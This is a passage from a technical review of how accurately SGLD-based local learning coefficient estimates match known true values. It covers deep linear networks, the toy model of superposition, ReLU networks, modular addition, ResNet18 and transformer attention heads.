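The settings in the earlier DLN test give a reason to suspect that SGLD's estimates become lower in larger networks. Furman and Lau write that larger models need smaller steps and therefore more of them. Yet from the 100K class to the 100M class, the step size falls by a factor of five while the number of steps stays at 50,000. Multiplying the step size by the number of steps, and then by t, shows how far each chain could equilibrate. The last column uses the short-chain formula for a quadratic direction and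 ignores γ:

| Class | Step size × steps | Multiplied by t | Curvature at which the loss reaches 95% of its final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1K and 10K | 5 × 10⁻³ | 43 | 0.069 |
| 100K | 5 × 10⁻³ | 362 | 0.008 |
| 1M | 2.5 × 10⁻³ | 181 | 0.017 |
| 10M and 100M | 1 × 10⁻³ | 72 | 0.041 |

The product of step size and chain length falls from 5 × 10⁻³ for the smallest networks to 1 × 10⁻³ for the largest. From the 100K class upward, the curvature needed to sample a direction well therefore rises fivefold, and the chains may miss more of the weakly curved directions. The two smallest classes don't fit this trend because they used only 100,000 data points. This makes t about eight times smaller, so the curvature needed was even higher than in the 100M class.

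This is inferred from the settings, not measured. Whether the estimates fall depends on how many directions lie below each threshold, and the papers don't specify the scale of the weights well enough to calculate that. If typical curvatures rise with size, the larger networks could be sampled just as well as the smaller ones.

The acceptance check that Lau and colleagues recommend becomes stricter as the number of steep directions grows. With M equally steep quadratic directions, an average acceptance probability of 0.9 requires ηa to be about 1.1/M^(1/3), which is 0.11 for a thousand directions and 0.011 for a million. But keeping the estimate's discretization error below 5% only requires ηa to be below 0.19, whatever the value of M. In a large network, the check therefore requires much smaller steps than this accuracy needs. Unless the user also runs a longer chain, these smaller steps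 reduce the discretization error but increase the error from unsampled directions.

Some reduction in step size is unavoidable if the batch size stays fixed. Consider a network with one matrix, H uncorrelated inputs and batches of B examples. Because the inputs vary from batch to batch, SGLD's discretization factor changes from 1/(1 − ηa/4) to approximately

1/(1 − (ηa/4)(1 + H/B))

With batches of 500, the extra factor 1 + H/B is 1.1 at width 50 and 7 at width 3,000, so the largest stable step is about six times smaller in the wider network. This happens even when the labels contain no noise. Larger batches reduce the effect, which is more complicated in deeper networks.

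The direction of the bias depends on what the experimenter keeps constant. If the step size and batch size stay fixed, estimates drift upward as networks get wider, and the chains eventually diverge. If the experimenter shrinks the steps to keep the chains stable but doesn't take more of them, the estimates drift downward.

Recent papers mention the bias but don't measure how it changes with size. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) notes that SGLD with a constant step size is likely to be biased even with unlimited steps, and lists measuring that bias as an open problem. The formula above gives the bias for a quadratic loss, but there is no comparable formula for degenerate minima in general.

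*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) warns that LLC estimates may be systematically biased. Its estimates for the Pythia language models, which range from millions to billions of parameters, are only in the hundreds. It also reports that the theoretical inverse temperature of 1/log n was too small for stable estimation. The low estimates could result either from an underestimate that grows with model size or from true LLCs that are very low, and we can't tell which without knowing the true values.

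The DLN results can't settle this question because they cover a very different range of λ relative to the number of parameters. At the special minima in the four-size comparison, λ was always at least 0.6% of the number of parameters. An estimate in the hundreds for a model with a billion parameters is less than 0.0001% of that model's parameter count.

There is good evidence that plain SGLD gives estimates that are too low on average at special minima when the step size is small enough to be stable. In all four size classes, its average there became correct only at step sizes where many chains diverged. In the separate test on small networks, Hitchcock and Hoogland found that larger steps did little to correct the underestimate and mainly caused more chains to fail.

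The published comparison doesn't separate the effect of network size from those of depth and rank, and the adaptive samplers sometimes overestimate the true value. These results therefore don't establish that estimates generally fall further below the true value as networks grow.

DLNs could provide a cleaner test. If the number of matrices and the ratio of rank to width stay fixed, λ/H² is almost the same at every width, so the networks would differ in size but have the same kind of minimum. An experimenter could choose the step size by a rule that doesn't use λ, run each chain until its loss levelled off, and plot the relative error against width.

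## Nonlinear networks with known coefficients

All the large networks tested so far were linear. Most real networks have units that can switch off. A ReLU unit, for example, outputs zero unless its input is positive. A small change in the weights can therefore change which units are active, which creates kinds of degeneracy that linear networks don't have. Only a few nonlinear networks have known coefficients, and most of them are very small.

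### The toy model of superposition

The main test uses a model that Nelson Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022 to study how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied a version that compresses six inputs into two numbers and then tries to reconstruct them:

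f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a 2 × 6 matrix and b contains six biases, so the model has 18 parameters. In each data point, one randomly chosen input has a value between 0 and 1 and the other five are zero. In this limit of very sparse data, Chen and colleagues can write the population loss as an explicit formula. The coefficients below are exact for this limit.

Each column of W can be drawn as an arrow in the plane, one for each input. Chen and colleagues proved that certain regular polygons are critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero. Three of them have known coefficients:

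- In the 6-gon, six arrows of equal length point to the corners of a hexagon.
- In the 5-gon, five arrows form a pentagon. The sixth is zero and its bias is negative, so the network always outputs zero for that input.
- The 5⁺-gon is the same except that the sixth bias is 1/12, the average value of that input.

To find the coefficients, Chen and colleagues computed the second derivatives of the loss and counted the directions in which it curves upward. At these three points the loss is locally a sum of squares, so each of these directions adds 1/2 to the LLC. Rotating all the arrows together never changes the loss. At the 6-gon and the 5⁺-gon this is the only flat direction, which leaves 17 that curve upward and gives an LLC of 8.5. At the 5-gon, the two weights and the bias of the unused input can also change freely, which leaves 14 and gives an LLC of 7.

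The estimate at each point used 5,000 data points, γ = 0.1 and ten SGLD chains of 10,000 steps. The step size was 5 × 10⁻⁵ for these three polygons.

| Critical point | Loss | True LLC | Estimate (standard deviation) | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 0.0687 | 7 | 7.71 (0.85) | 10% |
| 5⁺-gon | 0.0618 | 8.5 | 9.91 (1.27) | 17% |
| 6-gon | 0.0482 | 8.5 | 9.03 (0.59) | 6% |

All three estimates are too high, whereas every estimate for the polynomial networks was too low. The standard deviations measure how much individual chains vary. If each average includes at least six of the ten chains, the averages are uncertain by about 0.2 to 0.5, so chance is unlikely to explain all three errors.

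Chen and colleagues say that the estimates put the critical points in the order theory predicts. Among these three points, only two pairs can test that order, because the 5⁺-gon and the 6-gon have the same true LLC. The estimates for those two differ by 0.88, more than half the true gap between the 5-gon and the 6-gon.

### Why these estimates were too high

Large steps are not the main cause. With 5,000 data points, t is about 587. The published formula for the loss gives a maximum curvature of about 1.25 at the 6-gon, so discretization would add only about 1% even in the direction of steepest curvature.

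The filter that Chen and colleagues applied to the chains is a more likely cause. They discarded any chain in which more than 5% of the samples had a lower loss than the starting point, because such a chain had probably moved to a different critical point. They also chose the step size by hand so that most chains passed. Chains that reach lower losses give lower estimates, so removing them raises the average.

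The filter can also miss a chain that has moved. Only the sign of the sixth bias separates the 5-gon from the 5⁺-gon. The loss is flat while that bias is negative and falls as soon as it becomes positive. The 5⁺-gon's loss is only 0.007 lower than the 5-gon's, and a perfect sampler around the 5⁺-gon would average 8.5/587, or 0.014, above the 5⁺-gon's loss. By the quadratic approximation, about 4% of its samples would have a loss below the 5-gon's. A chain that started at the 5-gon but spent its whole run around the 5⁺-gon could therefore pass the filter and give an estimate of about 4.4 instead of 7.

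At the 5-gon, the flat region is also small compared with the distance the chain travels. The sixth arrow has no effect on the loss while it is shorter than about 0.3, but beyond that length it starts to activate the outputs for other inputs. In 10,000 steps, noise alone would move each of its two weights by about 0.7. The estimate then includes increases in loss from directions whose true contribution is zero. With more data, the chain would stay closer to the flat region, so this error should shrink.

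A separate experiment supports the theoretical coefficients. As the dataset grows, the ordinary Bayesian posterior should move from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, because the 6-gon's lower loss eventually outweighs its higher coefficient. The free-energy formula, with a rough correction for the prior, predicts this transition at about 600 data points, and Chen and colleagues observed it between 600 and 700 using a Hamiltonian sampler. Under the same assumptions, if the coefficients differed by 1 or 2 instead of 1.5, the predicted transition would be near 430 or 780 data points, respectively.

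That agreement depends on leaving a factor of ½ out of the loss used in the prediction, although the paper's printed likelihood multiplies the squared error by ½. Including the factor would move the prediction to about 1,300 data points, so the code probably omitted it too.

### More degenerate polygons

Chen and colleagues also estimated the LLC at 15 kinds of 4-gon, in which four arrows form a square or a distorted version of one. The loss is not analytic at most of these points because its second derivatives depend on the direction of approach. In the model with four inputs, they found that the standard 4-gon behaves like a minimum with a coefficient of 4, 4.5, 5 or 5.5 depending on the region. Under the volume law, the LLC would normally be the smallest of these. They have no theoretical values for six inputs, so their estimate of 5.30 for the standard 4-gon can't be checked.

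One of the 15 has an obvious LLC of 0, because every bias is negative enough to keep every unit off, which makes the loss constant nearby. The estimate was 0.000, but any sampler that stayed in that region would return the same number.

The order of the estimates for the other 4-gons depends partly on the choice of step size. At a fixed setting, chains started at very degenerate points often fell to a lower loss and gave negative estimates. Chen and colleagues therefore reduced the step size for these points, to as little as 5 × 10⁻⁷, but kept 10,000 steps. By the formula for a quadratic direction, the loss then reaches 95% of its final level only where the curvature is above about 1, compared with about 0.01 at the 5-gon and the 6-gon. The chains at the most degenerate points were thus effectively the shortest, which lowers their estimates further.

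The estimates fit this explanation. Starting from the network with every unit off, making one unused bias positive gives an estimate of 0.54, and making two positive gives 1.00. The loss has a curvature of 2 in each of these biases, so each should contribute one half. The chains may have accurately measured the contribution of these biases but little else.

For k from 5 to 8, the LLC of a standard k-gon is (3k − 1)/2 in any version of the model with at least k inputs. An experimenter could therefore easily set up a more systematic test by adding inputs, which adds parameters but leaves the true LLC unchanged, and checking whether the estimates also stay the same. The published estimates cover only the six-input version.

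### ReLU networks divided into linear pieces

Aoyagi has proposed a way to calculate learning coefficients for much larger ReLU networks. Fixed weights divide the inputs into regions according to which hidden units are active. Inside each region the network is linear apart from a constant, and the population loss is the sum of the regions' losses. In each region the loss behaves, up to constant factors, like the sum of squared errors in the coefficients of that linear function. Constant factors don't affect λ, so the problem reduces to one about products of matrices.

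For a network with one hidden layer, Aoyagi's theorem divides the hidden units into groups and treats each group as a separate two-layer linear network. The bias counts as an extra input that always equals 1. The learning coefficient of the whole network is the sum of the groups' coefficients, each given by the theorem for linear networks.

The argument assumes Gaussian noise, a network that can reproduce the true function exactly, and a prior that is positive at the true parameters. It first removes any unit that is off for every input and stays off when the weights change slightly. A further result allows a softmax function, which turns the outputs into probabilities, but the model still adds Gaussian noise to them.

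The paper's conclusion refers to ReLU networks in general, but the explicit formula covers only one hidden layer. The theorem also gives no method for choosing the groups or determining their ranks for a given w*. Aoyagi suggests using such values to check numerical calculations but reports no test of this kind.

There is also a problem when a unit has no incoming weight. The argument needs the regions to stay essentially the same when the weights change slightly, and near such a unit they don't. Take a network with one input between −1 and 1, one hidden unit and the output

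a · max(0, wx + b)

Suppose the true output is always zero, and take the minimum a = w = b = 0. When b < −|w|, the unit is off for every input and the loss is exactly zero. This condition holds on a quarter of the (w, b) plane, even arbitrarily close to the minimum, so the volume V(ε) never shrinks to zero and the LLC is 0. The corresponding linear network has a coefficient of ½. The rule for removing units doesn't help here, because a slight change in the weights can switch the unit on.

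The formula does supply usable reference values in simpler cases. If every unit is active for all the data, the ReLU network is locally identical to a linear one with biases, so the test would add little to the existing ones. A better choice is a network in which each unit switches on along its own boundary inside the data and has nonzero incoming and outgoing weights. Each unit then forms its own group. With M inputs, N outputs and H hidden units, the formula gives

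λ = ½H(M + N)

Counting the parameters directly confirms this. Each unit has M + N + 1 parameters including its bias, and the only change that leaves the function the same is to multiply the unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. An experimenter could build such a network at any width and know its LLC exactly.

It would still be an easy test of how the estimator handles degeneracy. With 100 inputs, 10 outputs and 1,000 hidden units, λ is 55,000, only slightly below the d/2 value of 55,500. Spare units would make the minimum much more degenerate, but they also create the cases in which the theorem is hardest to apply.

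### Modular addition as a test of scaling

Participants in an October 2023 hackathon in Melbourne tested the estimator on somewhat larger networks that learned modular addition. This means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a prime p. Such a network can memorize the answers or learn a general method based on waves of different frequencies, and researchers can identify the circuits that carry out this method.

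The expected coefficient came from an idealized network that solves the task with a single circuit, whose effective dimension grows in proportion to p. For a network that can only memorize, the coefficient was expected to grow in proportion to the number of examples, and therefore to p². To study memorization separately, the participants trained networks of the same design on a random table of answers in which the order of the two numbers didn't matter.

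The estimates grew almost exactly linearly with p for modular addition and roughly quadratically for the random tables. For random tables of up to 25 numbers, the estimates also matched the number of memorized examples up to a constant offset. Growth was less closely quadratic for larger tables, which the networks were too small to memorize well.

The estimates for modular addition were about twice the coefficient expected for one circuit, so their size agreed less well with theory than their growth did. The participants suggested that the sampler might have explored combinations of two circuits, but they didn't test this. The trained networks contained at least four circuits. Those for the largest prime had between four and seven, but their estimates differed by only about 10%.

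The linear growth alone would be weak evidence, because the number of parameters in these networks also grows linearly with p. But the same design gave quadratic growth on the random tables, so the estimate evidently depended on what the network had learned as well as on its size.

This doesn't establish that any individual estimate was accurate, because the reference was an idealized solution, not a coefficient derived at the trained parameters. A network that outputs probabilities can also keep lowering its loss on fixed answers by increasing its weights, so training may stop at a point that isn't a minimum. The participants reported agreement for an appropriate choice of SGLD settings, but it's unclear how much the factor of two depends on that choice. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) also reports having to tune SGLD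 for numerical stability in experiments on grokking, the delayed change from memorizing to generalizing.

### Exact values and upper bounds for other models

Older work covers many other nonlinear models, but some of the results are more useful for testing than others. Aoyagi describes the results for restricted Boltzmann machines (networks with one visible and one hidden layer) as exact. Other mathematicians have derived coefficients for naive Bayesian networks and for tree-shaped models with hidden variables. For networks with one hidden layer and for normal mixtures, the literature gives exact values in some cases and bounds in others.

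Lists of known coefficients can mix upper bounds with exact values. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues include a 2003 paper on mixture models by Keisuke Yamazaki and Sumio Watanabe among the exact results, although its title refers to upper bounds. Yamazaki and Watanabe's results for hidden Markov models, which describe sequences generated by unobserved states, are also upper bounds.

Imai's experiments on the normal mixture are the clearest test of a sampled estimate on any of these models, but they did not use SGLD. Aoyagi notes that researchers have used known coefficients to study Markov chain Monte Carlo methods more generally. However, no one appears to have published an SGLD test on restricted Boltzmann machines or hidden Markov models.

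An upper bound can reveal an overestimate only if it applies to the minimum being tested. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives local bounds for networks with one hidden layer and smooth activation functions, including polynomials. An estimate above the bound must be too high, but an estimate below it could still be too high or too low.

*A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (2026) instead bounds the global coefficient. For M inputs, N outputs and a very large number H of hidden units, its bound is

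λ ≤ (M/2) · [2NH^M/(M − 1)!]^(1/(M+1))

With one input, one output and 10,000 hidden units, the bound is about 71, even though the network has 20,000 weights. The ratio of λ to the number of parameters was much higher for the deep linear networks in the earlier tests. The bound is global, so an estimate of 200 at a particular minimum wouldn't contradict it.

Quadratic networks offer exact local values at any width. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* analyses networks whose hidden units square their inputs. With d inputs and one output, such a network computes a quadratic function of the inputs, which has (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 coefficients. If the units with nonzero output weights have incoming weights that span all d input directions, small weight changes can alter these coefficients in every direction. The LLC is then half their number:

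λ = (d + 1)(d + 2)/4

A quadratic network with ten inputs has a learning coefficient of 33, whether it has ten hidden units or ten thousand. Quadratic networks are therefore a good test of whether redundant parameters affect an estimator.

No exact coefficient appears to have been published for a complete layer of attention, the mechanism language models use to combine information from different positions. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues suggest freezing all but two weights of a transformer and computing the exact coefficient for those two. Their algorithm could do this if the loss in the two free weights can be replaced by a polynomial with the same coefficient, but they leave finding such polynomials for general networks to future work. The two-weight coefficient would give a true value in a real architecture, though testing against it would reveal little about how SGLD behaves when it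 moves millions of weights at once.

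## What the tests imply for large networks

Researchers mostly use the estimator on image classifiers and language models, whose true coefficients are unknown. They trust it there mainly because SGLD came close to the true coefficient in DLNs with up to 100 million parameters, and a trained ResNet or transformer is also a large network with a degenerate loss. This inference is reasonable as far as size goes, but trained networks differ from the test networks in other ways that affect the estimate.

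### What changes in a trained network

In the DLN tests, w* was an exact minimum or, after training on noiseless labels, very close to one. Training on real data usually stops somewhat above the lowest nearby loss. If the loss at w* is higher than at a nearby minimum by δ, and the sampler settles around that minimum, the estimate is too low by tδ, where t = nβ. With 50,000 training images, t is about 4,600, so a difference of 0.01 in the loss lowers the estimate by 46. This difference is larger early in training, so the estimate can rise later simply because the network is closer to a minimum.

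If the loss slopes without curving, only the prior limits how far the sampler goes. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, calculates that a perfect sampler then gives an estimate of −t²‖g‖²/γ, where g is the gradient. For t = 4,600, γ = 1 and a gradient of length 0.01, that is about −2,100.

Real data also may not match the network's predictions at any parameter setting. In that case, Watanabe's theorem depends on a condition about fluctuations in the log-likelihood, which the DLN tests satisfied automatically. The condition fails, for example, if two settings have the same minimal loss but make different predictions. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the condition is for real data. Real labels are also usually noisy, which makes minibatch gradients noisy at the minimum and raises SGLD's estimates.

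The theorem assumes a loss without kinks. The loss of a DLN is a polynomial, so it has none, but ReLU units introduce them. However, classifiers and language models usually use cross-entropy loss, which grows at most in proportion to the error in the network's outputs, while the squared error in the DLN tests grows with the square of that error. The gradients of cross-entropy may therefore grow more slowly away from the minimum, which would make the sampler's chains less likely to diverge.

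The true values helped researchers choose SGLD settings for DLNs. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues point out that without true values it is hard to tell whether a chain has converged, and tuning can take a lot of resources. Hitchcock and Hoogland add that nobody knows what determines the region a chain effectively explores. Chains stayed local enough in DLNs to give good estimates, but without knowing why, we can't tell whether they will in a transformer.

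### Degeneracy that deep linear networks lack

The codimension of a set of minima is the number of parameters minus the set's dimension. In a DLN, the LLC is always half the local codimension. Hitchcock and Hoogland warn that in general half the local codimension is only an upper bound on the LLC, so DLNs don't include every degree of degeneracy that a network can have.

The bound follows from the volume law. At a distance s from a smooth set of minima, the excess loss is at most a constant times s², so every point within a distance proportional to √ε has an excess loss of at most ε. If the codimension is c, those points have a volume proportional to ε^(c/2), so the LLC can't exceed c/2. The LLC is smaller if the loss rises more slowly than s². For example, the loss w⁴ has a single minimum and codimension 1, but its LLC is ¼ instead of ½.

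Half the codimension is at least ½ unless the loss is constant nearby. The five-layer polynomial network had a true coefficient of 0.024, so it was far more degenerate in this sense than any nonconstant DLN loss can be. SGLD's estimate for it was 75% too low, though nobody had tuned the settings for that network. The largest published errors therefore come from a kind of degeneracy that the large-scale tests did not include.

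Standard architectures have other features that DLNs lack. A ReLU unit that is off for every input has no effect on the output, so small changes to its weights usually leave the loss unchanged. Normalization layers rescale their inputs to a standard size, so scaling up the preceding weights doesn't change the output, but the curvature of the loss falls as the inverse square of the weights' norm. Noise in the sampling chain tends to increase this norm, so sampling can flatten the loss during the measurement. In a DLN, larger weights usually make the loss steeper.

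### What the ResNet18 comparisons measured

The true LLC of ResNet18 is unknown, so Lau and colleagues only compare estimates with one another. They trained the network on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and changed one training setting at a time. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum each gave lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy. In another experiment, stronger penalties on large weights also gave lower estimates.

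For each set of runs, the researchers chose the SGLD settings in one calibration run and kept them fixed. They repeated every training run with five random seeds. They removed negative estimates and diverged chains by hand, and reported that these cases were too rare to change the curves.

Fixed settings make the comparison fairer, but they don't ensure that the estimates measure degeneracy. In the learning-rate experiment, each chain ran for 3,000 steps of size 2 × 10⁻⁷. By the formula for a quadratic direction, the loss along a direction reaches 95% of its final level only if the curvature is above about 1.1. With a curvature of 0.01, it reaches about 3%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how many directions are steep, even though every quadratic direction contributes fully to the true LLC, however small its curvature.

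The learning rate directly limits how steep a minimum training can reach. With learning rate α, gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum in a direction of curvature h by 1 − αh at each step, so it can't settle where h exceeds 2/α. That limit is 400 at the lowest learning rate in the experiment, 0.005, and 10 at the highest, 0.2. If higher learning rates also lead to minima that are less curved overall, these short chains would return lower estimates even if the true LLC were the same in every run.

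The ResNet18 results are thus good evidence that the training settings changed how quickly the loss rises around the trained parameters, but weaker evidence that the LLC itself changed. Longer chains with the same step size would help separate the two explanations. If the differences came from slight curvature that the short chains missed, they should shrink as the chains get longer.

The same problem affects claims about the absolute size of the LLC. Lau and colleagues estimated an LLC of around 1,000 for a network with 1.9 million parameters trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and describe this as a tiny percentage of the number of weights. An estimate that counted only the steep directions would also be tiny by comparison. The forum post *Estimating effective dimensionality of MNIST models* reports comparable estimates for networks with about 120,000 parameters. This could mean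 that the LLC depends more on the task than on the network's size, or that the chains measured a similar number of steep directions in networks of both sizes.

### When a bias changes the order

A bias that every estimate shares leaves their order intact, but a bias that differs between the networks can reverse it.

The next example uses exact DLN coefficients and hypothetical sampling errors. Suppose a network of three 6 × 6 matrices has two checkpoints, each at a minimum of its own loss. At checkpoint A, the product has rank 2 and the matrices have ranks 2, 2 and 6, so the LLC is 16. At checkpoint B, the product and all three matrices have rank 3, so the LLC is 16.5. B has the higher LLC even though it is the most degenerate kind of minimum for its product and A is not.

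| | True LLC | Estimate if both are 10% low | Estimate if only B is 10% low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 16 | 14.4 | 16 |
| Checkpoint B | 16.5 | 14.85 | 14.85 |
| Change from A to B | +0.5 | +0.45 | −1.15 |

From the last column, a researcher would conclude that the network became simpler when it became more complex. The true coefficients differ by about 3%, so relative errors that differ by more than about three percentage points can reverse the order of the estimates.

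This kind of bias occurred in the small DLNs of Hitchcock and Hoogland, where SGLD was accurate at minima drawn at random but too low at the most degenerate ones. It doesn't always cause a misranking. If two minima of the same network compute the same function, the more degenerate one has the lower LLC, and underestimating it only exaggerates the difference. With true values of 18 and 15.5, a 10% underestimate of the second widens the gap from 2.5 to about 4. The order preservation rates in the DLN tests are weak evidence that checkpoints will be ranked correctly, because those networks had widely spaced coefficients.

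Cai used Imai's estimator, which is based on the variance of the sampled losses, and found a reversal in networks trained on MNIST. If each loss comes from a small batch, the variance also includes noise from the choice of batch. Cai measured this noise by evaluating the same parameters on several fresh batches, then subtracted it.

At epoch 40, noise accounted for an estimated 77.5% of the uncorrected variance. Between epochs 40 and 100, the uncorrected estimate fell in all five training runs. The corrected estimate fell during the middle of training and then rose. The correction is unbiased for whatever path the chain took, so the noise had obscured a real change in the losses along that path. The true LLC may still not have risen, because the correction doesn't remove errors caused by a short chain or a checkpoint that isn't a minimum.

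### Checks that need no true value

Furman and Lau compared SGLD, which uses minibatches, with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, which uses the whole dataset at every step and corrects its numerical error. They tested both on a ReLU network with ten inputs, ten outputs and two hidden layers of 20 units, using datasets of 100 to 100,000 points. The two samplers gave almost identical estimates at every dataset size, and SGLD was much faster on large datasets.

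This agreement is evidence that minibatches and finite steps caused little error in that network. It doesn't rule out errors that both samplers share. They used the same starting point and step size, so if the chains were too short, both estimates would be too low. The labels were also noiseless, so the agreement may not hold on real data. By the earlier formula, label noise of unit variance would make SGLD's estimate about seven times too high in a direction of curvature 1, given 100,000 data points and the test's batch size of 32 and step size of 10⁻⁵.

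Dividing one layer's weights and biases by a positive number α and multiplying the next layer's weights by α changes neither the function a ReLU network computes nor its LLC. Lau and colleagues varied α over eight orders of magnitude and found that the estimate stayed the same up to sampling error.

The rescaling experiment used step sizes set by hand for each layer to compensate for the rescaling, because SGLD would otherwise have needed impractically small steps. When the step sizes and noise are matched, the rescaled chain makes the same moves as the original in rescaled units, apart from the effect of the prior, so most of the invariance is built into the test. A failure would reveal a coding error or a strong effect of the prior, but an estimate that is 50% too low before rescaling would still be 50% too low afterwards. The experiment also doesn't test whether an adaptive sampler would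 find suitable step sizes by itself.

If the loss is still rising, the chain is too short, but a chain can also be too short when its loss trace looks flat. Suppose half of the quadratic directions have equilibrated, while in the other half the excess loss has reached only 2% of its final level. The estimate is then 49% too low, but it rises by only about 0.2% over the last tenth of the chain, which is easy to miss in a noisy trace.

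*The rank of the Hessian.* The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its rank q is the number of directions with nonzero curvature. At a minimum with d parameters,

q/2 ≤ λ ≤ q/2 + (d − q)/4

Each curved direction contributes ½ to the coefficient, which gives the lower bound. The upper bound comes from the volume of a box whose sides are proportional to √ε in the curved directions and ε^(1/4) in the flat directions. At a minimum, the loss has no cubic term involving only flat directions, so every point in a small enough box of this shape is within the tolerance.

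In the 4 × 4 regression model where both matrices had rank 2, the Hessian had rank q = 12 and the model had d = 32 parameters. The bounds on the LLC are 6 and 11, and its true value is 7.5. For a large network, the interval between the bounds can be too wide to be useful. With a million parameters and a Hessian of rank 10,000, it runs from 5,000 to 252,500.

The lower bound is more useful because it can show that an estimate is too low. Software can find the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, which are its curvatures along perpendicular directions, without storing the whole matrix. If 10,000 of them are clearly positive at a minimum, an estimate of 3,000 must be too low. Very small eigenvalues are harder to distinguish from zero, so in practice the count gives a conservative bound. An estimate of 20,000 would satisfy the bound but could still be wrong.

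Another check would be to compare the ordinary estimate with the variance estimate. If the excess loss in a quadratic direction has reached a fraction ρ of its correct level, that direction adds ½ρ to the ordinary estimate and ½ρ² to the variance estimate. When ρ is 0.5, these contributions are 0.25 and 0.125. The check requires estimating the variance from many independent chains and subtracting batch noise.

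This comparison can reveal errors that cancel in the ordinary estimate. In the earlier example with one steep and one shallow direction, a badly chosen step size gave an ordinary estimate of 1.00, exactly the true value, but the variance estimate would be about 1.14. The two estimates also differ when the loss has a slope, since Cai shows that on a linear loss they have the same size but opposite signs. A direction in which the chain has hardly moved adds almost nothing to either estimate, so agreement between them doesn't rule out that error.

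### One attention head and two samplers

Hitchcock and Hoogland tested whether the advantage of RMSPropSGLD, which adapts its step size to each parameter, extended from DLNs to a language model. They used a four-layer, attention-only transformer with eight heads per layer, trained for 75,000 steps on text from the Pile, a large public collection. They estimated the LLC of individual heads by varying one head's weights at a time and keeping the rest of the network fixed.

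The published curves are for the second head in the third layer, at four step sizes from 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻³. RMSPropSGLD was more consistent than plain SGLD. It returned NaN when its steps were too large, whereas plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate numbers.

The comparison between SGLD and RMSPropSGLD is less even than it looks, though the practical lesson about visible failure is useful. RMSPropSGLD divides its step size by the typical size of each parameter's gradient. If that size is 0.01, a nominal step of 10⁻³ becomes a step of about 0.1. The same four settings therefore covered different ranges of actual step sizes for the two samplers, and SGLD might have given consistent curves in another range.

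The head's structure gives an exact upper bound on the LLC. Each head has four 256 × 32 matrices, or 32,768 weights if we ignore biases. The query and key matrices affect the output only through their product, so an invertible 32 × 32 change to one can be undone in the other. This gives 1,024 directions that leave the output unchanged, and the value and output matrices give another 1,024. If all four matrices have full rank, the codimension is at most 30,720 and the LLC is at most 15,360. That is only 6% below d/2, so comparing an estimate with this bound would reveal a severe overestimate but not a moderate one.

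### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Several recent studies use adaptive samplers. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* uses SGLD with RMSProp-style step sizes on transformer language models, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* does the same for agents that learn from rewards. In the second study, the loss depends on settings that vary between training runs, so a difference between two estimates could come from the loss rather than the agents. The study can avoid this by measuring all the agents with one fixed loss function.

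Some work still uses plain SGLD. For example, *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* tuned it for numerical stability, but stability alone doesn't rule out steps that are too small.

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) used the same kind of sampling as LLC estimation to study how individual training examples affect a DLN. It first calibrated the sampling by comparing LLC estimates with the true value for the same architecture and data. RMSPropSGLD did better than plain SGLD, and its results changed little over a range of values for its two extra settings, so the study fixed those settings and narrowed the range of γ.

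For its main result, however, the study chose the settings that best matched the effect of actually removing training examples, rather than the true LLC. That is a sensible target for measuring influence, but the chosen γ of 5,000 is far above the values of 1 to 10 that Lau and colleagues recommend for LLC estimation. Settings that work well for one use of the samples may not give an accurate LLC.

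Cai calibrated on two losses with a known local learning coefficient (LLC), u² and u²v², before moving to MNIST networks. The LLC is ½ for both, but at the settings used for u²v², even a perfect sampler would give a variance estimate of about 0.42 because of the multiplicity. Cai therefore compared the estimates with what a perfect sampler would return at the same settings, not just with the true LLC, to separate the sampler's error from the method's.

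Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, looked for a similar reference in the language model Pythia-1B. They estimated the geometry of its 144 attention heads and feedforward blocks at 154 training checkpoints. With standard localization, SGLD moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples were no longer usefully local. When localization was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the estimate reflected only the prior.

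This is the clearest evidence that settings that work in DLNs can fail in a large language model. Ji and colleagues responded by limiting the samples to an explicit region where the predictions stay the same. They also calculated what a perfect sampler would estimate if the loss were exactly quadratic, by summing ½ · th/(th + γ) over all curvatures h. This calculation applies the localization formula from the hand-solved quadratic to a real network.

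The quadratic calculation gives a reference value for an estimate at a particular t and γ, but not for the LLC itself. If the samples stay where the quadratic approximation is good, a large gap between the estimate and the reference value suggests a sampling error. If the samples go further, the gap also includes the effect of the higher-order terms that make the LLC differ from a count of curved directions. The comparison alone can't separate that effect from sampling error.
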